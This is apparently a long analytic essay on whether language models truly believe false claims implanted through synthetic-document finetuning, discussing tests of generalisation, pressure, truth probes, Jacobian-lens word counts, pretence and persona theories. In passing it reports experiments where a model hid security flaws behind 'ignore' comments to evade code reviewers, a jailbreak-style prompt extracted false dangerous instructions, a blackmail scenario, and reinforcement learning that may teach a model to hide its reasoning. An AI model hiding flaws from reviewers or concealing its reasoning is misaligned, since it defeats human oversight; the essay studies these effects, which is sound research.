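Three answers are too few to compare the methods, but they show a weakness in the scoring. The judge's instructions for Fermi estimates require specific details of the false claim, and a number that merely moves in the expected direction does not count. A model can therefore score well by mentioning the claim without using it in the calculation. The test doesn't measure how much the estimate changed, which is what matters by the standard of Jeffrey's rule.

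The document-trained model's answer also includes an invented neuroscientist and an invented hedge fund's 23% improvement in accuracy, both from the backstory. Memory of the documents explains those details, but it explains the step from traders' psychology to university enrolments less well, unless some of the documents discussed finance courses.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of the backstory. Paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. The researchers conclude that variety makes the model connect the claim to the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents are also more likely to contain the consequences being tested, so copying could explain part of the difference.

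### Holding the claim under pressure

The prompted models did well on generality, but their acceptance of the claims was shallow. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. For the Kansas claim, the prompted model then correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the claims, this instruction lowered agreement substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the document-trained models.

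In the second test, the model read a text containing the implanted claim and had to find what was false in it. Document-trained models usually missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. In the third test, a debate, another model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often conceded, while document-trained models tended to defend the claim with details from the backstory.

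The debates may have been a weaker test than they sound. In the Kansas example, the opponent mainly argues that a margin of 52 to 48 is too narrow to change the law immediately. Since a narrow majority can still pass an amendment, this is a poor argument that anyone who sincerely believed the claim should reject.

Better evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search gave the model a detailed account of the truth, its agreement with the implanted claims fell substantially. The researchers count this as a practical weakness, because a model working as an agent might come across such an account. But on Grace Helton's view, a state must be able to respond to evidence to count as a belief, so this result supports belief more than continued agreement would have. However, the untrained model accepted a detailed *false* account from the same search tool about as readily, so much of the change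 may be deference to whatever the model has just read.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, and tested whether more reasoning would lead it to reject them. They varied the number of steps, the depth of analysis, the time the model was told to imagine spending, and the exact number of reasoning tokens. None of these changes consistently reduced agreement with the claims. In the baking example, the model acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. The model switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that point, so the result is weak evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer. They also suggest that training has not taught models to use their reasoning to question what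 they firmly accept.

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about dangerous subjects, including a recipe for a petrol bomb made largely of orange juice and baking soda. They then used a very long prompt designed to overcome the model's refusals, and the model almost always gave the false instructions. This shows that the new information took priority over the old, but the old information may still have been in the model.

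Slocum and colleagues found that more plausible claims were easier to implant. On most tests, the probability the model assigned to each false answer before training explained around 60% of the variation in how well the claims were implanted. Less plausible claims also needed more varied evidence. One egregious claim was that code reviewers skip anything below an "ignore" comment. Agreement with it on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without reducing the amount of training. A Bayesian would expect something similar, since someone who starts out nearly certain that a claim is false needs stronger evidence to accept it.

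### A model that uses a law and calls it false

One implanted claim replaces the r² in Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², with r³. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then reduce the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter.

After training on documents about the cubic law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues gave the model one backstory for the cubic law and another for the inverse square law, and asked which was more likely to be true, it recognised that gravity doesn't follow an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in Llama 3.3 70B, which used the cubic law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, so it had not become just an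 isolated formula.

A sincere believer could do some of this. The request to criticise a text tells the reader that something in it is false. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in the cubic law, and the text also contains four other claims, each with credence 0.99. If the claims are independent, and she learns that at least one of them is false, her credence that the law is false becomes:

P(law false | at least one false) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.74

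She believed the law before she saw the request, and now reasonably picks it as the likely mistake. But this doesn't explain Haiku's answer when it compared the two backstories. Learning that one of two rival laws is false doesn't favour either, so someone with credence 0.9 in the cubic law should still choose it. To choose the square law instead, she would have to find the case for it more convincing, and Haiku had backstories for both.

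The model might instead be like a student who uses a formula from a bad textbook because she expects the examiner to want it. In Bratman's terms, she accepts the formula for the purpose of the exam without believing it. As with the wedding cakes, a tester could check by raising the stakes, such as by asking for the orbit of a satellite about to launch.

A third possibility is a person with a fragmented mind, who has learned both laws but never compared them, and who recalls one when calculating and the other when judging. Some evidence favours this explanation. Slocum and colleagues asked models to criticise an answer containing an implanted claim and then answer the original question again. For the egregious claims, the new answers agreed with the implanted claim much less often. David Lewis presumably corrected his beliefs about Nassau Street in much the same way once he noticed they conflicted.

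Fragmentation fits the gravity results best, but it does little to defend the claim that the model believes the cubic law. Each of Lewis's beliefs would have seemed true to him if he had considered it alone, whereas the model seems to give up the cubic law when asked whether it is true. On accounts where a belief is supposed to be true, the model's response to that question matters most. The results support the claim that the model behaves as if the cubic law holds *when it calculates*, which is useful for prediction but well short of belief. Schwitzgebel would probably call it an in-between case. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, similarly describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies and no crisp beliefs that a tester could easily check.

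Actions also need careful interpretation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always rejected the claim when it compared the true and false backstories. Stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments. Someone who doubted the claim might do the same, since a comment takes little effort to write and might work. An action is better evidence of belief when it would be a serious mistake if the claim were false. Setting a commercial oven to 450 °F is an example, because it would burn the cakes.

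### Probes for implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models. They trained a probe on 200 simple statements that assign real things to categories, then applied it to answers about the implanted claims. A claim counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false.

Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both scored well on this test, except on the most egregious claims. But the prompted models had given up many of the same claims under pressure, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a model firmly accepts a claim.

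In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because some of the implanted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training. If it still identified the left-out claim as false, some direction in activation space separated implanted falsehoods from truths.

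The probes detected most of the false claims implanted through documents, but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues take high error rates like these to suggest that the model genuinely believes the claims.

That inference is weakest for events after the cutoff, because the model's training text contained nothing about what really happened. The three earlier events are better evidence, since the training text contradicted the claims about them. But one of those claims concerns the last speaker of Jedek, a little-known language of Malaysia, and a small model may have learned little about that subject in training.

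Even when a probe flags an implanted claim as false, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues examined one strict probe with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. Some features that counted against a statement responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected of a truth probe. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model represents some implanted claims more like suppositions than facts. But features for what is normal or conventional counted in a statement's favour. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may partly have detected that the claims were surprising, which doesn't mean that the model disbelieved them.

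The probe caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff when the researchers left the implanted true claims out of its training. Training on synthetic documents evidently changes the model in ways unrelated to truth. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, a tester would also need to show that the model *uses* the difference the probe detects.

### Neighbouring beliefs in smaller models

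Slocum and colleagues mostly asked whether answers agreed with the implanted claim. *What happens when you train models on false facts* instead measured how much a probe's readings changed for related statements. The author trained versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on three false claims. The table gives the average probe readings before and after training, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

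| Claim | Statements | 3B before | 3B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | Implanted | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| | Downstream | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | Negated | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| New dwarf planet | Implanted | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Downstream | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| | Negated | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | Implanted | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
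| | Downstream | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| | Negated | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

In the smaller model, the readings for downstream statements rose for all three claims, but the readings for control claims changed as well. In the larger model, the control readings mostly stayed the same, but the downstream readings rose only for the arithmetic claim. For the baking claim, the reading for the implanted statement rose by 0.38 while the downstream average barely changed. Taken at face value, this is the same isolation that Stich found in rules of grammar.

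However, the readings are hard to treat as credences. Before any training, the probe gave 0.94 to a dwarf planet that nobody had discovered, and 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places. The averages for the downstream statements and their negations should also add up to 1, but for the dwarf planet in the smaller model they add up to 1.20 before training (0.82 + 0.38) and 1.25 afterwards. Either the model's credences were incoherent or the probe was measuring something else, such as how plausible a sentence sounds.

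Training also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two neutral datasets left it almost unchanged, which suggests that the false content was responsible. But training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject may explain part of the effect.

Among related statements, probe readings near 0 or 1 tended to change more than those in the middle. Gärdenfors's idea of entrenchment might lead one to expect the opposite, although a high probe reading need not mean that a belief is entrenched. *Layer of Truth* also found that continued pretraining on a small amount of false text could reverse uncontroversial facts.

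*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used a different kind of training, on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shifts were weaker on questions further from the original topics, but they still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

### Traces of the training

A claim can influence many of a model's answers because the model accepts it, or because training has made the subject unusually prominent. Slocum and colleagues found clear signs of such prominence when they trained models on synthetic documents alone. One implanted claim exaggerated the success of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In the paper's illustration, the model brings up Relyvrio as an example when a user asks about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

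Some models could also name the subject of their training when the researchers told them that they had recently learned something false. They named it about as often when told that the information was true, so the answers reflected how prominent the subject was rather than a hidden judgment that the claim was false. The models named the subject especially often when asked about surprising beliefs, probably because the documents so often described the claims as surprising.

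This prominence also shows in the models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 specially trained models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the trained model's activations as it wrote made it produce text resembling its training documents. With the difference added, a model trained on the baking claim wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

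An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned a constant feature of the training documents too thoroughly. When they removed the difference, the model became worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text.

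Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France isn't usually inclined to mention it while reading about football. If a model tends to mention 450 °F almost anywhere, its answers about ovens and budgets may change together without any inference from one to the other. Prominence probably doesn't fully explain the generality results, because Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced it in their main experiments by using the web pages and the tag. Their final models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

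Mixing in unrelated text removes most of the trace in the activations, but in some cases the model also learns the claim less well. A tester can check whether the claim is still prominent by including control questions about nearby subjects where it is irrelevant, such as how to clean an oven or choose a cake tin. If the model brings up 450 °F there, its training has led it to mention the figure even where it is irrelevant, so the same figure in a repair budget is weaker evidence that the model has drawn a conclusion.

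## Telling belief apart from pretence

A model might also use 450 °F everywhere because it is pretending. An actor playing a baker in a world of hotter ovens would set the stage oven to 450 °F and warn the apprentice about burns, then go home and bake at 350 °F. To pretend well, she has to work out what a believer would say, so her answers about the consequences match a believer's. This is the main objection to treating passing the test as evidence of belief.

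Bayes' rule puts the objection precisely:

P(belief | pass) / P(pretence | pass) = [P(pass | belief) / P(pass | pretence)] × [P(belief) / P(pretence)]

The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose believers and pretenders both pass 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds between belief and pretence. More questions of the same kind don't help, because the product of their ratios is still 1.

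A pass can still count against other explanations. Suppose the tester starts with equal credence in belief, pretence and an isolated edit. She expects a model that believes or pretends to pass 90% of the time, and a model with only an isolated edit to pass 10% of the time. After a pass, her credence in belief and her credence in pretence each rise from 0.33 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47. She has nearly ruled out the isolated edit, but she still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the model lacks the belief. To tell belief from pretence, she needs a test that pretenders fail more often than believers.

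### A model told to pretend

In 2025 a researcher repeated some of Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.3 70B and used pretence to check the tests. The implanted claim was that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when in fact the sugar helps to preserve it. Wang and colleagues had measured belief in four ways: a multiple-choice question that left out the true answer, another that included it, open questions about the topic, and a request to reason about which of two versions, one true and one false, was correct.

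Stating the claim in the prompt scored poorly on everything except the first measure. The researcher then told the model that the claim was false but to pretend it was true. This scored 100% on all four measures and stayed at or near 100% in two stress tests. One added a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, and the other added the true fact.

Nobody would say that this model believed the claim. If a pretender passes every time, a perfect score on these measures is no evidence for belief over pretence, because the likelihood ratio can't be above 1.

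Deliberately fooling these tests doesn't show that they fail on models nobody has tampered with. A pregnancy test is still a good test even though a person can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The problem is more serious when researchers use the tests to choose between methods of implanting claims, because a method that accidentally teaches the model to pretend will get excellent scores. Stronger models may have more reason to treat an implausible claim as a cue to role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that larger and newer models generally found most of the scenarios in one deception benchmark unconvincing.

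### Claims that would be dangerous to act on

The same researcher proposed a test based on user safety. Post-training teaches chat models not to help people hurt themselves, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim might stop pretending when a user is about to be injured, whereas a model that sincerely believes it would see no danger. The new implanted claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions came from users who clearly meant to drink it undiluted.

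No method scored above about 20%, and instructing the model to pretend scored highest. It is possible to pass the test, since the model readily recommends Gatorade. But the document-trained model also did badly on open questions about the bleach claim, so it had probably not learned the claim. A commenter suggested that the documents were faulty, because the language model that wrote them may have been reluctant and left the claim out of some or contradicted it in others. The training also used only 10,000 documents, compared with 40,000 in the original work. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether well-made documents would produce a model that passes.

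Even a sincere believer might fail this test. Someone can accept that bleach replaces lost electrolytes and still remember that it burns the throat, so she should tell the user not to drink it. The commenter's alternative partly avoids this problem by using a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only when combined with something else. For example, researchers could implant the claim that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The documents would not need to mention injuries, and the model would have to infer the dangerous answer.

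Both versions of the test assume that a model avoids harm whatever role it is playing, which isn't always true. The Chinese model R1 gave harmful answers in a scenario that its prompt labelled as fiction, and it acknowledged the label in its written reasoning. A model like that could pass the test while only pretending to hold the belief.

Another proposal uses training to draw out what the model knows. Researchers would implant 100 false claims, train the model to tell true claims from false ones using 50 of the implanted claims as examples, and test whether it identifies the other 50 as false. If the model already knew which claims were false, a little training should be enough to make it use that knowledge. Researchers would also have to implant some true claims, as in Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe test.

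### Whose belief does an edit change?

Calling a model's statements pretence assumes that the model believes something else. A model trained to predict many people's writing may have no single point of view from which to hold that other belief.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. A probe identified the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from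 the average activations for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

The network as a whole has no consistent opinion, although many of its articles do. One can write its probability for a statement s, after some text x, as a sum over types of author:

P(s | x) = Σ P(s | author) × P(author | x)

Training on the baking claim could change either factor. It might change what the model predicts every kind of author would write about cakes, which would be something like a change of belief. Or it might only make one kind of author more likely. Many answers would then shift together because the model was writing as a different kind of author, without inferring any consequences from the claim.

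Predicting text even rewards the skill that the intervention test measures. In another of Andreas's examples, a text begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to work out what else its author would believe. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on many people's incompatible opinions to hold beliefs as a single agent, and that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in a given context. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play.

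Hase and colleagues consider this a serious problem for editing. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" doesn't specify whose belief it is meant to change. If it changes only one simulated speaker, the new answer may disappear when a prompt brings out a different speaker. They also discuss the view that a model is like a database, which has no aim of its own to be truthful or consistent. A database that gives 450 °F in one entry and 350 °F in another is neither pretending nor failing to revise its beliefs, and any blame for the contradiction belongs to the people who built it. Post-training for truthful answers somewhat weakens both the simulated-speaker view and the database view.

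### How post-training settles on a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the simulator view for today's chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They find it reasonable to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, but more doubtful to attribute them to the network that produces it. On this account, the question about the cakes is whether the *Assistant* believes they bake at 450 °F.

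Training is then partly evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might, although bird names imply nothing about the number of states. Training on the false claim about 450 °F might likewise turn the Assistant into a careless cook. A tester can check for this by adding control claims about other common kitchen mistakes, which a careless cook would make but a competent cook with one false belief would not.

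Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network behind the Assistant has aims of its own. If it has none and runs the character the way an operating system runs a program, only a character could be pretending, such as the Assistant when a user asks it to play Darwin. If the network does have its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask, even the Assistant's sincere answers could be part of an act.

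In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 historical personas, ten of them real people, to test whether models believe what they say in character. They included false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, which Darwin probably believed. After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as its persona 98% of the time. But when a user replied that many experts disagreed, it stood by the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the persona would also have accepted. It often gave up the false belief while staying in character.

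If the true statements stand in for things the model believes, surviving that challenge has a likelihood ratio of about 65/14, or 4.6, which is evidence against shallow role-play. But deeper training in a character largely removes this advantage. It raised the defence of false beliefs to 62%, and the model reasoned from them 70% of the time. The score on a truth probe, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, barely moved after the lighter training (a rise of 0.05) and rose by 0.12 after the deeper training.

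The largest change came from training on bad medical advice, which was not meant to teach the model a character. Such training can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A model trained this way defended false statements 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and the probe reading for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas this training partly reshapes the model's view of the world. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change in the Assistant's character. The two explanations are compatible if the beliefs belong to the Assistant, since changing its character may also change its view of the world.

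### One model that accepts any claim

Synthetic document finetuning needs a separate training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to accept any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. The risk of pretence is unusually clear with this method, because the model could learn either to take the claim as fact or just to act as if it were true when the tag is present.

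The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields and had language models write documents that assumed each claim was true. In training, each document followed a tag containing its claim, and the model learned to predict only the document. The researchers also included true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They added ordinary requests with an empty tag, an irrelevant claim or no tag. They then tested the model, mainly a version of Qwen3-8B, on claims it had never seen.

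Their main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. A response that begins "the provided facts state" counts as a failure because it attributes the claim to someone else instead of asserting it as the model's own knowledge. On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the claim, then subtracted 1995 from 2023.

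The rule about citing the prompt makes sense for the researchers' purpose but is an imperfect test of belief. A person who learned about an election from a newspaper can name the newspaper and still believe the result. The trained models did worst on events after their knowledge cutoff. They tended to attribute their knowledge of these events to the prompt, which really was their only source. The rule can also miss pretence, because a model that pretends well would never mention the prompt.

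Model size may also matter. A model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of what looked like belief was the model following the tag.

The models held to claims less consistently when a user pushed back. In one test, the user first asked the model to reconsider, then said they had checked authoritative sources that contradicted its answer. The tag-trained model held to a tagged claim through both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained in the ordinary way on a single claim held to it even more often, but they also became more likely to accept invented things as real, such as a mineral called orrenite. They gave such inventions an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.12 for the tag-trained model and 0.01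 for the original.

To make the model cite the tag less often, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate, and the share of conversations in which the model withstood both challenges rose to 55%. But the researchers warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. The reward makes a pretending model more likely to pass, which lowers the likelihood ratio, so a pass is weaker evidence of belief. In one failed run that illustrates the danger, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its belief rate reached 1.0.

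The method also had little effect with the kind of claim that motivated it, statements about the model's own situation. In a simulated office where a model could blackmail an executive, a tagged statement that the setting was real didn't clearly change how often it did. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed such statements.

### Looking for the word "false"

Since training could have taught the model to hide its doubts, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this tool to find words that a model is ready to use but may never write. It measures how a small change to the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, at that token and later ones, and averages the effect over many texts:

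J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying a new set of activations by J gives an estimate of what they contribute to the final layer. The model's usual last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words. For example, when a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the list includes "unsafe" before the model has begun its reply.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model read the tag.

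| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tags | Unseen false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tags | True | 0.010 |

The tag-trained model registered almost no difference between true and false claims. This is better evidence of belief than its answers alone, because the training never directly rewarded a low count. Yet when the researchers tested the trained models on a separate set of false statements, the count was between 0.31 and 0.34 without the tag and 0.01 or less inside it. The models could still register that the statements were false, but the tag almost completely suppressed that reaction. Pretence might produce the same pattern, as with an actor who stops thinking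 about the real world once she is on stage.

Sutradhar and Roger's English word list doesn't include "fictional" or "disclaimer", so their count could miss a model that treats the tagged claim as part of a story. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 different characters and found that these two words often ranked highly just as it was about to reply. They rarely did when it answered as Claude, or in the same model before post-training. Post-training seems to give the model a standpoint of its own, and it registers other roles as departures from that. Counting those words as well would be a direct check for pretence.

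A low count is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and training on many documents that confidently assert false claims may make the model less disposed to say "false". Gurnee and colleagues showed that training a model to voice ethical principles when asked to reflect also brought related words into its activations when it wasn't asked to reflect, so changing what a model would say can change what the lens finds.

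Even internal measures of truth can change with the role a model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B that still worked when a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. Afterwards, false answers to questions about chatbot consciousness registered as true along this direction, while the readings for basic science facts stayed roughly the same. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings shifted back and forth as it changed roles. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect on the readings.

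Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since a sincere change of mind would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. Their result seems to conflict with the small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The results may differ because an instruction to be Darwin, like a story, makes the pretence explicit, whereas a conversation draws the model into a position without doing so. In either case, the model could still be pretending when an internal reading is "true", so a tester should check whether the reading stays the same when the role changes.

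### Pretence that never ends

A defender of the test can reply that if pretence goes on long enough, it becomes hard to tell from belief, even in principle. A model might use 450 °F in every conversation, whatever the stakes, abandon the figure only when it meets good evidence, and never show an internal sign of treating it as fiction. It is unclear what would make this pretence. The actor is pretending because she bakes at 350 °F at home, but there is no setting in which this model uses a different figure. It would count as a believer by the standard of Schwitzgebel's belief\*.

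Someone who thinks, like Hofweber and colleagues, that beliefs are supposed to be true can still resist this conclusion. A state whose function is to follow a script is correct when it matches the script, even if the script is false. On this view, whether a model has a belief depends on its training history as well as its behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward their model for agreeing with false claims in the tag, so the model is a doubtful case of belief however consistent it becomes.

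The reply is persuasive on accounts that identify belief with a pattern of behaviour, but only for pretence that never stops. No finite test can show that a pretence will never stop, and the pretence in these experiments does stop. The instruction to pretend about honey lasts for one conversation. Sutradhar and Roger trained their model to accept a claim only when the claim is in the tag, and without the tag, the model rejects it as readily as it did before training.

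## Probing and altering internal representations of truth

The word counts that Sutradhar and Roger took from the Jacobian lens reflect what a model is disposed to say. Researchers use truth probes to look for something closer to belief, an internal state that marks a sentence as true whether or not the model is about to say so. A representationalist will want to know whether such a state exists and whether the model relies on it. Early probes found states that matched the truth on one set of sentences but not on slightly different ones. Researchers have since begun to alter these states too, which gives better evidence about what the model does with them.

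### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Many truth probes use *logistic regression*. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and save its activations a, usually at the last token. The probe converts these into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the direction w and the constant b. Each statement has a label y, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and training reduces the average of this penalty:

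−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a true statement, the penalty is about 0.11 if p is 0.9 and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. After training, w is a truth direction, but it may differ from the direction found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

Azaria and Mitchell published a well-known early version in 2023, using small neural networks as probes instead of a single direction. They trained the probes on statements about several subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on a subject left out of training. Accuracy was high, so the model seemed to have an internal state that tracked truth across subjects.

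Their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added the negated sentences. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, when guessing would score about 50%. This happened even though Levinstein and Herrmann had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

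In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe how a probe meant to detect truth could instead detect how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects association will label both sentences true, even though the second is false.

Adding negations to the training data removes that confusion but leaves others. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can label only settled, unambiguous statements. Nearly every true statement in such a dataset is also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. If one of these properties matches the labels on every training sentence, a probe that detects it fits the training data just as well as one that detects truth. Truth and these properties no longer coincide on questions such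 as whether people have free will, but nobody can supply agreed labels for those questions.

A high probe reading on an implanted claim may not show whether the probe tracks truth or wide acceptance. The 450 °F claim is neither true nor widely accepted in reality, but the synthetic documents describe a world where professional bakers use that temperature. A model that learns from them may therefore represent the claim as both true and widely accepted.

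### Probes trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to probe for truth without labels. They worried that a model trained on human text or ratings might learn to repeat human mistakes on questions that people can't answer reliably. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

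For each yes-or-no question, they write one version with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No". For the cake example, these might be "Do cakes bake at 350 °F? Yes" and "Do cakes bake at 350 °F? No". They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the word itself. The probe then gives the two versions the values p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of this loss:

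L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither value is close to zero. With values of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25.

The loss stays the same if the values are swapped, so CCS can divide statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, which meant no probe could score below 50%. The second term also makes the output a poor measure of credence. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the model is.

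Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Its accuracy was 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the five models that generates text from left to right, as today's chatbots do.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked the model directly, but the CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe apparently used information that the misleading examples hadn't changed. The examples didn't mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

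Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on plain statements and their negations, using a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. The loss came close to zero but accuracy was only 50 to 57%, so the probe had learned a feature that satisfied the constraint but wasn't truth.

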